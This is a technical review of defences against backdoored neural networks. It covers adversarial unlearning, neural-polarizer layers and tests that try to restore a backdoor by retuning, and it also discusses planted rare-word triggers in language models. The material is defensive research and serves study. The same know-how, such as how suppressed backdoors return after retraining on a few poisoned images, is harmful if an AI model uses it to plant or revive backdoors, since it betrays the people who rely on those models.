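| Label unknown, one perturbation | Fair, since one pattern works on nearly every image but unrelated ones may too | Poor, since one residual may not work on other images and nothing steers the search toward the target |
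| Label unknown, separate perturbations | Fair, since many perturbations will be irrelevant | Fair, for the same reason |
| Label known, one perturbation | Good | Depends on how well residuals transfer between images |
| Label known, separate perturbations | Good, though with more freedom than it needs | Good |

### A tighter bound that doesn't need a fixed trigger

Wei and colleagues extend their bound on the attack success rate (ASR) to a defender who knows the target label. They define the targeted adversarial risk, $R_{\text{tadv}}$, as the share of images outside the target class that some change in $S$ can send to the target label. It can't exceed the ordinary adversarial risk, which includes images that can be sent to any wrong label. If the attacker's changes lie in $S$, it is also at least the ASR, because it includes every image that the trigger sends to the target label.

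They then add the comparison with the frozen backdoored model. For images on which the trigger originally worked, the targeted sub-adversarial risk, $R_{\text{tsub}}$, counts only changes that make both models answer with the target label. For the few other images, it counts any change that makes the model under repair do so. This gives

$$R_{\text{bd}}\le R_{\text{tsub}}\le R_{\text{tadv}}\le R_{\text{adv}}.$$

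In the earlier example, the trigger originally worked on 98 of 100 images. The table adds invented counts for a known label. Each count is the number of images for which $S$ contains a change of the given kind. For the 2 images on which the trigger originally failed, only the answer from the model being repaired matters.

| Kind of change | Of the 98 images | Of the other 2 | Upper bound on the ASR |
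|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 80 | 2 | 82% |
| The target label | 30 | 1 | 31% |
| The same wrong label from both models | 10 | 2 | 12% |
| The target label from both models | 3 | 1 | 4% |

In this example, the frozen model tightens the bound more than the label does, and using both gives the tightest bound. The gain from knowing the label depends on $S$. If $S$ is large, a search can probably push most images to any label, so $R_{\text{tadv}}$ may be only slightly below $R_{\text{adv}}$.

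In their formal statement of this result, Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker's change to each image lies in $S$ and that the attacker adds the same $\Delta$ to every image. The second assumption would exclude SSBA and, strictly speaking, Blended.

The derivation uses only the first assumption. Like the argument for the untargeted bound, it treats each image separately and doesn't require the images to share a trigger. The second assumption seems to be carried over from the universal bound, which does need it. The targeted bound therefore applies to both SSBA and Blended, provided their changes fit in $S$. A defender who requires one perturbation for all images still needs the fixed-trigger assumption, with or without the label.

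### Untargeted searches already favor the target label

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) found in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that untargeted searches also tend to find the backdoor, which makes knowing the target label less valuable. They computed untargeted adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 models and recorded the label each model gave them. A clean model spread its wrong answers evenly, with about 11% going to each of the nine wrong classes. Models with a WaNet backdoor gave the target label to more than 40% of the examples, whichever of the ten classes was the target. Mu and colleagues report the same tendency for other datasets and for triggers that add, blend or reflect a pattern. They don't list triggers that hide a string in the image, as SSBA's do.

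They also compared the images' internal features and found that adversarial examples made from the backdoored model were closer to triggered images than those made from a clean model were. They suggest that the backdoor leaves some neurons very sensitive to the trigger, and that an adversarial search activates these neurons because that is an easy way to change the answer. Some of the similarity may arise simply because images that a network gives the same label tend to have similar features in its later layers.

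Mu and colleagues support the finding with a theorem about a linear classifier whose attacker adds a fixed patch to every image. The theorem gives a lower limit on how much of the adversarial perturbation points in the direction of the patch. As a share of the perturbation's length, the limit can never exceed

$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}}\approx 0.38.$$

This is far more than chance, since two random directions in the space of CIFAR-10 images typically overlap by about 0.02. But it allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger, so it doesn't show that the two are "very similar", as Mu and colleagues describe them. It also doesn't cover deep networks or sample-specific triggers.

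The Progressive Backdoor Erasing defense computes untargeted adversarial examples, fine-tunes the model on them with their true labels, and then fine-tunes it on unperturbed images. It needs neither the trigger nor the target label. If the defender has the poisoned training set but no clean images, the method starts from a random sample of that set, uses the repaired model to pick out images that are probably clean, and repeats the process with them.

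A rate of 40% still means that up to 60% of the examples lead to other labels. The rate should also fall as the repair weakens the backdoor, because the trigger's direction stops being an easy way to fool the model. An untargeted search may then drift toward unrelated changes while part of the backdoor remains, whereas a search for the target label would keep looking for the remaining part.

BI-BAU requires the perturbations used in unlearning to closely match the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Neural Polarizer*) proposed the method in their 2026 paper on catastrophic forgetting. They describe the model as learning three tasks in order: classifying clean images, responding to the trigger, and unlearning the trigger. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill when a network learns a new task, and it is worse when the tasks are similar. The unlearning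 task should therefore closely resemble the backdoor task and differ as much as possible from the clean one. In practice, a perturbation should reproduce the backdoor's features without changing the main content of the image.

They treat the search for such perturbations as a blind inversion problem, which means recovering something when the process that altered it is also unknown, as in sharpening a photograph without knowing what blurred it. They solve it with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities with the current model and updating the model with those estimates. Searching for perturbations and updating the weights are both parts of this loop, through which they seek the most probable weights given the data and some prior assumptions.

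BI-BAU's basic objective leaves images of the target class out of the adversarial training, so the defender must know the target label. Zhu and colleagues also extend the method to an untargeted search for defenders who don't know it. Their matching condition suggests why the label should help. If the target is "airplane", a change that makes the model classify a dog as an airplane has more in common with the backdoor task than one that makes it classify the dog as a cat. The condition doesn't require every image to have the same trigger.

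### All four searches on Blended and SSBA

In *Neural Polarizer*, Zhu and colleagues ran all four searches with the same repair method, so the results can be compared directly. They froze the backdoored model and inserted one new layer near its end. They trained this layer, a linear transformation of the model's internal features, to remove the trigger's features and keep the rest.

The layer starts out changing nothing. In each training step, a search finds perturbations for a batch of clean images, and the layer then learns to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

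- The first is the ordinary error on unperturbed images.
- The second, $-\log(1-p_t)$, has the same form as SAU's unlearning loss but uses the label $t$ at which the search aimed.
- The third rewards a high probability for the true label of the perturbed image and penalizes the most probable wrong label.

The standard version, NPD, is not given the target label, so it guesses one for each image. The guess is the wrong class that the current model scores highest before any perturbation. For a picture of a dog, that might be "cat". NPD then searches for a separate perturbation that produces this label.

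The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned and 5% available to the defender as clean images.

| Search | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: ASR | SSBA: clean accuracy | SSBA: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.44% | 97.71% | 92.88% | 97.07% |
| Label unknown, one perturbation | 86.35% | 10.77% | 84.31% | 52.36% |
| Label unknown, separate perturbations | 92.35% | 3.86% | 91.49% | 14.22% |
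| Label guessed for each image, separate perturbations (NPD) | 91.18% | 0.41% | 90.88% | 2.77% |
| Label known, one perturbation | 91.88% | 0.03% | 91.61% | 2.46% |
| Label known, separate perturbations | 91.33% | 0.83% | 91.82% | 0.83% |

Knowing the label helped in every case, and more on SSBA than on Blended. With one perturbation for all images, it lowered the ASR by about 50 points on SSBA and 11 on Blended. With separate perturbations, it lowered the ASR by about 13 points on SSBA and 3 on Blended. These results contradict the idea that a search aimed at a known label works only on fixed triggers. Even with one perturbation for all images, such a search left SSBA with an ASR of only 2.46%.

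The choice between shared and separate perturbations mattered most when the target label was unknown. In that case, separate perturbations did better on both attacks, by about 7 points on Blended and 38 on SSBA. When the label was known, the shared perturbation was ahead by 0.8 points on Blended and behind by 1.6 points on SSBA. Zhu and colleagues cite this comparison to support their conclusion about the two kinds of attack.

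Differences this small could come from chance in training, and Zhu and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. Their other results help show whether the pattern is real. The table gives the ASR after repair when the label was known.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: one perturbation | CIFAR-10: separate | Tiny ImageNet: one perturbation | Tiny ImageNet: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
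| BadNets | 1.44% | 0.62% | 0.01% | 1.28% |
| Blended | 0.03% | 0.83% | 0.00% | 0.18% |
| LF | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.30% |
| Input-Aware | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| SSBA | 2.46% | 0.83% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Eight of these ten comparisons match the tendency Zhu and colleagues describe. BadNets on CIFAR-10 goes the other way, and SSBA on Tiny ImageNet is a tie. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the single perturbation did better, with an ASR of 3.24% compared with 7.47%. This fits the pattern only if WaNet counts as a fixed trigger. The tendency is probably real, but all the differences in the table are below 2 points.

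Clean accuracy may matter more to a defender. On Tiny ImageNet, separate perturbations kept clean accuracy 2.5 to 4.3 points higher than the single perturbation did on all five attacks. For Blended, they left 49.72% clean accuracy and 0.18% ASR, compared with 46.24% and 0.00% for the single perturbation. Most defenders would prefer the first result, even though Blended is a fixed-trigger attack.

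The label didn't always help. On WaNet with separate perturbations, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.41% without the label and 7.47% with it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that WaNet has no visible pattern to find, so disturbing the network more broadly works better than unlearning changes toward one label. The label was hardly needed on BadNets, where all four searches brought the ASR below 2%. But the single perturbation without the label cut clean accuracy on BadNets from 91.82% to 79.35%.

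### How far to trust the comparison

The searches differ in their loss weights as well as in the two choices. Zhu and colleagues gave the second and third losses a weight of 0.1 when the label was known and 0.4 in NPD, and they don't state the weights for the two untargeted searches. If those also used 0.4, the heavier weight could explain some of their loss of clean accuracy. It probably can't explain their higher ASR, because more weight on unlearning should remove more of the backdoor.

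The Blended results are also inconsistent. Neural Cleanse failed to repair the Blended model, but the model's clean accuracy and ASR afterwards (93.69% and 99.76%) differ from those listed for the undefended model (93.44% and 97.71%). Some defenses may therefore have run on a different Blended model. The gap is small compared with the effect of the label, but larger than the 0.8 points between the two searches that used the label.

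Zhu and colleagues limited perturbations to an $\ell_2$ norm of 3 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical Blended trigger may have a norm of about 3.5, slightly above that limit. The repair still worked, as it did for other triggers that exceeded SAU's limit. Zhu and colleagues don't report recovered accuracy.

Results for I-BAU raise a further doubt. I-BAU also looks for one perturbation without knowing the label, but it retrains the whole network and uses the hypergradient. The two *Neural Polarizer* papers give these figures for its ASR after repair:

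| Dataset | Blended | SSBA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.82% | 2.89% |
| GTSRB | 96.39% | 0.18% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.58% | 84.64% |

I-BAU did better on SSBA than on Blended on all three datasets, whereas the polarizer's version of the same search did much worse on SSBA. A single untargeted perturbation therefore does not necessarily fail on SSBA. The repair method can matter more than the form of the trigger, and the four-way comparison shows how the choices affect one method.

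### The cost of aiming at the wrong label

The known-label results assume that the defender has the right label. In a follow-up, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, tested what happens if the label is wrong. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model with a Trojan trigger, which is a fixed pattern, and trained the same kind of layer with searches that aimed at four different things:

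- With the attacker's label, the ASR fell steadily and clean accuracy hardly changed.
- With a label other than the attacker's, the backdoor survived.
- With random labels, the ASR rose and fell during training.
- With no label, the ASR also rose and fell.

Without a label, the ASR rises and falls, as one would expect if an untargeted search finds the backdoor at some points and loses it at others. This is a practical problem because the defender can't measure the ASR and so can't tell when to stop. Zhu and colleagues ran this test only on the Trojan attack, so it doesn't show whether SSBA would respond the same way.

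Combining this result with the earlier table gives a rough idea of how accurate a label estimate must be. Suppose that a wrong label leaves the ASR where it started, and that the defender uses separate perturbations. If the estimate is right with probability $q$, the average ASR on SSBA after repair is

$$q\times0.83\%+(1-q)\times97.07\%.$$

This is lower than the 14.22% left by the search without a label only if $q$ is above about 86%. On Blended, where that search left 3.86%, $q$ must be above about 97%. A defender who uses one perturbation for all images has more to gain from a guess, so the thresholds fall to about 47% for SSBA and 89% for Blended.

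With separate perturbations, a label estimate as accurate as LoRAcle's (86.7%) would do about as well as no label on SSBA and worse on Blended. This compares only average ASR. Using an estimated label is also riskier, because the repair either works very well or fails almost completely.

NPD guesses a label for each image and updates the guesses during training, so it doesn't rely on one estimate of the target. But its guesses can also be wrong. When Zhu and colleagues trained NPD on Blended with only the first two losses, the ASR was still 98.32%, compared with 99.63% with the first loss alone. The second loss lowers the probability of the guessed label, so it does little if the guess is wrong. Training on the true labels of the perturbed images makes every wrong label less likely, including the attacker's. Used without the second loss, this training lowered the ASR to 2.01% or less.

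Some attacks have no single target label. In the all-to-all version of BadNets, every class has a different target, so a search aimed at "airplane" would cover about a tenth of the backdoor on CIFAR-10. NPD's separate guesses lowered this attack's ASR from 74.42% to 0.89%. Even with the right label, a search may find natural features of the target class instead of the trigger, and giving each image its own perturbation makes this error more likely.

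### Reading the label from the attack itself

A defender may not need to know the target label in advance, because when a trigger works, the backdoored model predicts that label. Zhu and colleagues use this in CNPD, the class-conditional version of their method. They train the inserted layer against changes toward each class in turn. For each incoming image, they first run the original backdoored model to get its prediction, then run the model again with the inserted layer set to remove changes toward the predicted class.

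When the backdoored model classifies a dog image containing the trigger as "airplane", the layer removes whatever could have caused that prediction. It applies the same setting to an image of a real airplane, where it must leave the prediction unchanged.

The accompanying bound counts the images for which some allowed change can produce the label that the backdoored model gave their triggered version. It assumes that the trigger originally works on every image and stays within the size limit. Under these assumptions, the count equals Wei and colleagues' $R_{\text{tadv}}$. The trigger can again differ from image to image.

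The three versions of CNPD differ in how they make the layer depend on the class. The replicated version trains a separate layer for each class. The embedding version adds a code for the class to the features that enter a single layer. The attention version uses the class to weight the features. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR.

| Method | CIFAR-10: Blended | CIFAR-10: SSBA | GTSRB: Blended | GTSRB: SSBA |
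|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPD | 91.18% / 0.41% | 90.88% / 2.77% | 97.32% / 2.44% | 98.02% / 3.45% |
| Replicated | 92.06% / 0.19% | 91.98% / 2.76% | 97.53% / 0.52% | 98.15% / 0.29% |
| Embedding | 92.12% / 0.59% | 91.46% / 1.21% | 97.15% / 0.00% | 97.80% / 0.00% |
| Attention | 92.46% / 0.07% | 92.10% / 0.04% | 97.62% / 0.00% | 98.12% / 0.02% |

The attention version did better than NPD on both attacks and both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it also left a lower ASR than the search with a known label and separate perturbations, which left 0.83% on each attack. The label can't explain all of the improvement, because the methods also differ in where the layer is inserted and how long they train. But the results show that a defender who starts without the label can remove both backdoors almost completely.

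Covering every class can make training slow. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the replicated version took 504 minutes to train, compared with 8.5 minutes for the attention version and 7.2 for NPD. CNPD also has to keep the backdoored model and run it on every image, so it filters the backdoor's effect without removing the backdoor from the original weights.

A difference between the two runs' answers also suggests an attack. On CIFAR-10, this test detected 99.64% of Blended images and 99.95% of SSBA images, with false alarms on 4.16% and 5.55% of clean images, respectively.

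## Whether unlearning one trigger removes the backdoor

Even a defense that changes the model's weights, which CNPD does not, may leave the backdoor in them after lowering the ASR to zero. In one test, Zhu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU, used adversarial training to lower an SSBA model's ASR to 0.00%. When they briefly retrained the repaired model on a small set of images that included five poisoned ones, the ASR rose to 98.90%.

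For example, suppose a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and a trigger adds 5 points to the score for "airplane". A dog image normally scores 3 points higher for "dog" than for "airplane", so with the trigger it scores 2 points higher for "airplane". If a repair cuts the trigger's contribution to 2 points, "dog" scores 1 point higher and the attack fails. But the model still responds to the trigger, and retraining only has to add a little over 1 point to bring the attack back. Attack success rate (ASR) depends only on which score is highest, so it is the same whether the repair cuts the trigger's contribution to 2 points or to zero.

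A repair can also be incomplete because the model no longer responds to the attacker's trigger but still responds to other patterns that have the same effect inside it.

### Alternative triggers

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that such patterns always exist. The networks in the paper condense the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features before the last layer assigns a label, so very different images can have similar features. If poisoned training has trained the last layer to output "airplane" whenever the features shift in a certain direction, any pixel change that causes this shift should work as a trigger.

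The paper's estimate of the direction is the average of the triggered images' features minus the average for the same images without the trigger, scaled to length 1. To check the estimate, the paper shifts the features of 100 clean images along this direction in a BadNets model, leaving the pixels unchanged. The average probability of the target label rises from about 7% with no shift to about 90% at 60% of the shift the trigger causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

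The search for alternative triggers is a form of projected gradient descent. For each image, it looks for a small change that maximizes

$$-\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\hat y\big)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x+\delta),d\rangle$$

where $\varphi$ gives the features, $d$ is the estimated direction and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term rewards the target label, and the second rewards features that lie further along $d$. The table shows how often the original and alternative triggers produced the target label on CIFAR-10, before and after two repairs. NAD trains the model to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean one, and BAN fine-tunes it while disturbing its neurons.

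| Attack | Before repair: original / alternative | After BAN: original / alternative | After NAD: original / alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.30% / 99.78% | 11.73% / 80.88% | 8.92% / 63.38% |
| Blended | 83.98% / 99.53% | 9.44% / 87.48% | 7.86% / 79.11% |
| WaNet | 60.29% / 100.0% | 8.58% / 81.96% | 10.37% / 68.06% |
| Input-Aware | 88.32% / 92.36% | 21.13% / 74.22% | 10.43% / 85.02% |

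Clean CIFAR-10 models also gave the target label to about 10% of triggered images, probably because the test included images that belonged to the target class. So the original triggers had almost stopped working after most of these repairs, while the alternative triggers still worked on most images.

It is less clear that the alternative triggers use the backdoor, because the paper tested clean models only with the attackers' original triggers and doesn't report how often the same search succeeds on them. The WaNet result adds to the doubt, since the alternative triggers worked on every image even though the original worked on only 60%.

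The second term of the search is meant to make the search use the backdoor, but the paper also finds that moving along $d$ mainly raises the target label's score in the last layer. Any change that produces that label will therefore probably move the features along $d$ to some extent. When both searches could change each value by up to 32/255, an ordinary targeted search without the second term did as well or better on ResNet-18 in all twelve combinations of attack and dataset.

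These triggers are also less useful to an attacker than the original. The attacker would need the model's weights and a new search for each image, and with that access could probably fool a clean model too. A single alternative trigger that worked on many images would be stronger evidence of a surviving backdoor, but the paper leaves the search for one to future work.

One result in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* contradicts the finding by Mu and colleagues that untargeted searches favor the target label. On a WaNet model, only 1.03% of untargeted adversarial examples received that label, compared with more than 40% in Mu and colleagues' work, and the target was among the least common wrong answers. The difference may be due to the paper's models, which started from networks trained on ImageNet and whose WaNet backdoor was weak. Still, a defender can't count on an untargeted search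 to find the backdoor, which makes knowing the target label more valuable.

### Unlearning the alternatives

In the paper's unlearning tests, fine-tuning on the original trigger with true labels brought that trigger's attack success rate close to chance, except on Input-Aware models, but new searches still found alternative triggers. Fine-tuning on alternative triggers had even less effect. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the alternatives used for unlearning still worked 97.70% of the time for BadNets, 95.73% for Blended and 99.28% for WaNet.

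The paper states that this procedure also fails to remove the original trigger, but the percentages are for the alternative triggers and don't measure how well the original worked afterwards. They suggest that training on a fixed collection of perturbations is weak protection against another search. SAU and the polarizer methods instead search again as the model changes.

For Input-Aware, the unlearned alternatives worked only 17.76% of the time, which the paper treats as a partial success. But an ordinary targeted search with the same limit of 8/255 reached 22.34% before unlearning, so there may have been little to remove. With a limit of 32/255, new alternatives worked 73.75% of the time after unlearning.

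The paper did not test SSBA, but its argument would apply if SSBA's different residuals all shift the features in a similar direction. A defender could then weaken the backdoor without the encoder or the hidden string by unlearning any set of changes that caused the same shift. This would help explain why a single perturbation aimed at the target label worked on SSBA in the polarizer tests. Input-Aware is the closest attack in the paper, but its results may not carry over to SSBA because its trigger generator trains together with the classifier, while SSBA's encoder never interacts with the classifier.

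### Restoring a suppressed backdoor

Retraining a repaired model on a few poisoned images is a more direct test of whether the repair was complete. If this quickly restores the backdoor but has little effect on a clean model, the repaired model has probably kept part of the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues ran this test, called retuning, on models repaired by several defenses.

The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 after repair and then after retuning. The first row is an ideal case in which the defender unlearns the real trigger. ANP and RNP remove suspicious neurons, and PAM is an earlier method designed to resist retuning.

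| Repair | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | 0.1% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.8% | 0.0% → 26.1% |
| BTI-DBF | 5.4% → 88.6% | 82.6% → 96.5% | 8.0% → 97.7% | 3.8% → 29.1% | 1.8% → 2.3% |
| ANP | 0.6% → 3.6% | 4.3% → 27.5% | 0.6% → 6.9% | 4.2% → 51.6% | 0.7% → 44.9% |
| RNP | 0.7% → 1.7% | 3.8% → 21.6% | 3.1% → 20.7% | 3.0% → 45.8% | 0.4% → 92.5% |
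| SAU | 3.0% → 96.9% | 8.0% → 45.2% | 1.8% → 96.1% | 6.8% → 68.5% | 2.7% → 73.5% |
| PAM | 0.0% → 58.1% | 0.4% → 20.0% | 20.3% → 19.4% | 8.3% → 9.6% | 5.8% → 1.9% |
| BI-BAU, label known | 2.4% → 3.7% | 1.6% → 8.9% | 2.2% → 12.3% | 5.1% → 13.3% | 1.6% → 2.8% |
| BI-BAU, label unknown | 2.7% → 3.6% | 0.1% → 4.3% | 1.3% → 12.8% | 3.8% → 7.0% | 2.1% → 7.0% |

A low ASR after repair does not reliably predict a low ASR after retuning. RNP and BI-BAU both brought the ASR of SSBA close to zero, but retuning raised it to 92.5% for one method and at most 7.0% for the other. SAU lowered the ASR on all five attacks to 8% or less, and retuning then raised it to between 45% and 97%.

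Neither Blended nor SSBA was consistently easier to restore on CIFAR-10. SSBA came back more strongly after ANP, RNP and SAU, and Blended after BTI-DBF and PAM. The comparison is uneven because Zhu and colleagues retuned with one poisoned image for Blended and five for SSBA. On Tiny ImageNet, only Blended came back, even with fewer poisoned images. After SAU, its ASR rose from 20.3% to 96.6%, while SSBA's fell from 5.5% to 0.6%.

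The ideal repair didn't always pass either. Retuning restored SSBA to 26.1% and Refool, which adds a reflection to each picture, to 70.8% on CIFAR-10, and it restored Blended to 42.3% on Tiny ImageNet. Unlearning the real trigger may leave traces, or a few poisoned images may be enough to reteach part of the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models strongly resist retuning, which favors the first explanation, but clean models may also differ from repaired ones in other ways.

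Some differences in the table could come from variation between runs. For BTI-DBF on Blended, the ASR after repair is 82.6% here but 5.6% in another table in the same paper.

Retuning also requires the ability to train the model. An attacker who can only submit images needs another method, such as using the model's outputs to learn how to alter the images. In tests of one such method, the average ASR over ten attacks was 45.7% after SAU and 5.8% after BI-BAU with the label unknown. The corresponding averages for retuning were 77.7% and 12.5%.

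Zhu and colleagues also looked for traces of the backdoor by measuring how closely a repaired model's internal responses to triggered images resemble the backdoored model's. A clean model scores about 0.12 and a backdoored one about 0.88. These scores don't always agree with the retuning results. For SSBA, SAU scored 0.04, lower than a clean model, but retuning restored the backdoor to 73.5%. For BadNets, ANP scored 0.62, but retuning restored the backdoor to only 3.6%. If both tests used the same or similar models, at least one of them doesn't reliably show whether the backdoor is gone.

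### What complete unlearning would require

Zhu and colleagues derive a condition for complete unlearning. Let $\theta_c$ be the weights of a model that never learned the backdoor, $\theta_b$ the weights after it learned the backdoor, and $\theta_u$ the weights after repair. They use the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights near their starting values. For an image $x$, the difference in output between the repaired model and the clean one is then

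$$\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot\big[(\theta_b-\theta_c)+(\theta_u-\theta_b)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta f_0(x)$ describes how each weight affects the output. The first difference in the brackets is what the backdoor changed, and the second is what the repair changed. Complete unlearning requires the whole expression to be zero for both clean and poisoned images.

The repair must cancel the backdoor's effect on poisoned images. It must not change the output for clean images, because the derivation assumes that learning the backdoor did not change it either. The repair should therefore move the weights back along the direction in which the backdoor moved them, and leave alone anything that clean images depend on.

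A simple model might have two weights, the first affecting only its predictions on clean images and the second only its response to the trigger. If poisoning raised the second weight by 5, lowering it by 5 removes the backdoor completely. Lowering it by 3 leaves 2 points of the trigger's effect, as in the earlier example, though the ASR may still fall to zero. Lowering the first weight reduces clean accuracy without affecting the backdoor.

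Zhu and colleagues say the two changes must cancel exactly to unlearn the backdoor completely, but their proof doesn't establish this. The product can be zero even if the changes don't cancel exactly, as long as what remains doesn't affect the images in question. Exact reversal is one way to unlearn the backdoor completely, but there may be others.

They tested the idea by adding two groups of loss terms to ordinary adversarial training, one to preserve performance on the clean task and the other to steer unlearning toward the backdoor. The averages cover the BadNets, Refool, Input-Aware and SSBA attacks on CIFAR-10.

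| Training | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR, before → after retuning | SSBA, before → after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.12% | 5.32% → 65.67% | 1.00% → 78.50% |
| With clean-task terms | 87.08% | 10.15% → 74.62% | 0.00% → 98.90% |
| With backdoor terms | 80.82% | 3.00% → 6.82% | 2.10% → 1.80% |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.16% | 1.60% → 5.50% | 2.60% → 2.50% |

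The terms aimed at the backdoor account for nearly all the resistance to retuning, which supports the condition. But one of them rewards distance from the backdoored weights, giving more weight to changes in the parameters that matter most to the unlearning examples. Because the distance is squared, the term rewards reversing the backdoor's change as much as extending it by the same amount. Some of the benefit may therefore come from moving the weights far in any direction.

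The condition is hardest to meet when the clean task and the backdoor rely on the same features. SIG shows that a fixed additive trigger is not necessarily easy to remove. It is a clean-label attack, so the model learns the trigger's stripes together with genuine features of the target class. On CIFAR-10, retuning after BI-BAU raised SIG's ASR from 1.60% to 64.24% with a known label, and from 0.46% to 33.77% with an unknown one. On Tiny ImageNet, SIG's ASR after retuning reached 96.72% with an unknown label.

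BI-BAU's results may also be better than a real defender could expect. Zhu and colleagues used different settings for SIG, Refool and several other attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose settings this way. When Zhu and colleagues designed attacks to mix backdoor features with those of the target class, the average attack success rate after retuning stayed at 7.70%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.61 points.

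### When unlearning one trigger suppresses others

Experiments on language models show that unlearning can have wider effects than the defender intended. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two put it in uppercase or lowercase, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

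Researchers removed one backdoor at a time by inserting its trigger into 1% of the training texts and leaving the normal continuation in place. After 20 training steps, they tested all eight backdoors. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the suppression.

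Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected the fixed-sentence backdoors, although removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing the language or style.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each part of the network changed its response to a given trigger during a removal. They then compared these changes with those from removing that trigger directly. The more similar the changes, the lower the remaining attack success rate (ASR), with average rank correlations between 0.875 and 0.945 on the four Llama and Qwen models. The ASR usually stayed high until the changes became similar enough, then fell sharply.

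This correlation fits the idea that backdoors share internal features, but doesn't establish that as the cause. A removal that happens to suppress the French backdoor will make the network respond to the French trigger much as it would if that backdoor had been removed directly. The measure also records the size of each part's change but not its direction.

Bouger and colleagues point out that the model may simply have learned to ignore sequences of three rare words. That could explain much of the transfer, but not why the fixed-sentence backdoors survived, since their triggers also had this form.

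Removing one backdoor also weakened others learned at an earlier stage of training. The Gaperon models learned their French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the larger model, removing one of these six, the lowercase backdoor, weakened the two language backdoors. The researchers therefore propose that defenders plant and remove their own backdoors, hoping to remove an attacker's as well. This would help when the defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, though an attacker could try to design a backdoor that relies on different parts of the network.

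### Training on many triggers

A defender can also train on a range of triggers to try to make unlearning carry over to other triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) does this for text classifiers with a method called TICU. They designed TICU to avoid a problem with gradient ascent, which unlearns a backdoor by increasing the model's error on poisoned examples.

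Gradient ascent lowers the target label's score and raises the scores of all the other labels, without favoring the true one. If the target label is "sports", a science article with the trigger might therefore be classified as "business" instead. The ASR would fall even though the article is still misclassified. This problem, called trigger shifting, resembles the results of the image repairs that had a low ASR but poor recovered accuracy.

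TICU draws a trigger from a chosen distribution and inserts it into a clean text. It then trains the model to give the clean and triggered versions similar label probabilities and internal features. Other loss terms preserve accuracy on clean text and keep the weights close to their original values. If the two versions have the same probabilities, the trigger has no effect on the answer that could shift to another label.

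Chapagain and colleagues report that TICU improves accuracy on triggered text and reduces trigger shifting compared with existing methods. But they assume the defender knows the triggers or can reconstruct them, and they give no guarantee for triggers outside the training distribution. Keeping the weights close to the backdoored model may also make the backdoor easier to restore, if BI-BAU resists retuning partly because it moves them further away.

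For images, a comparable method could mix Blended's pattern into clean images at several opacities, or generate SSBA residuals from several strings, which would again require the encoder. Without the encoder, the defender would have to search for perturbations, and the repair's success would depend on how closely these resembled the residuals in the model's feature space.

### Whether the findings conflict

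The studies disagree mostly because they test different things. Bouger and colleagues tested the other triggers planted in their language models. These triggers all looked alike but caused different behavior. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested alternative triggers that looked different but produced the same label, each found by a new search with full access to the model. Unlearning could well suppress the planted triggers without preventing a new search from finding others that work.

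Retuning is a separate test of how easily the model can relearn the original trigger. The language-model study measures suppression only by ASR, so its suppressed backdoors could return as easily as those in the image models that SAU repaired.

In image models, unlearning one trigger can carry over to others, at least as measured by attack success rate (ASR). Every method that trains on substitute triggers depends on this, including those that reduced SSBA's ASR to below 1% without its encoder. BI-BAU's results suggest that the repair can last if the substitutes match the backdoor closely enough, but neither a perturbation shared across images nor a separate one for each image guarantees such a match. Defenders can't easily check for a match, because the retuning test requires poisoned images.
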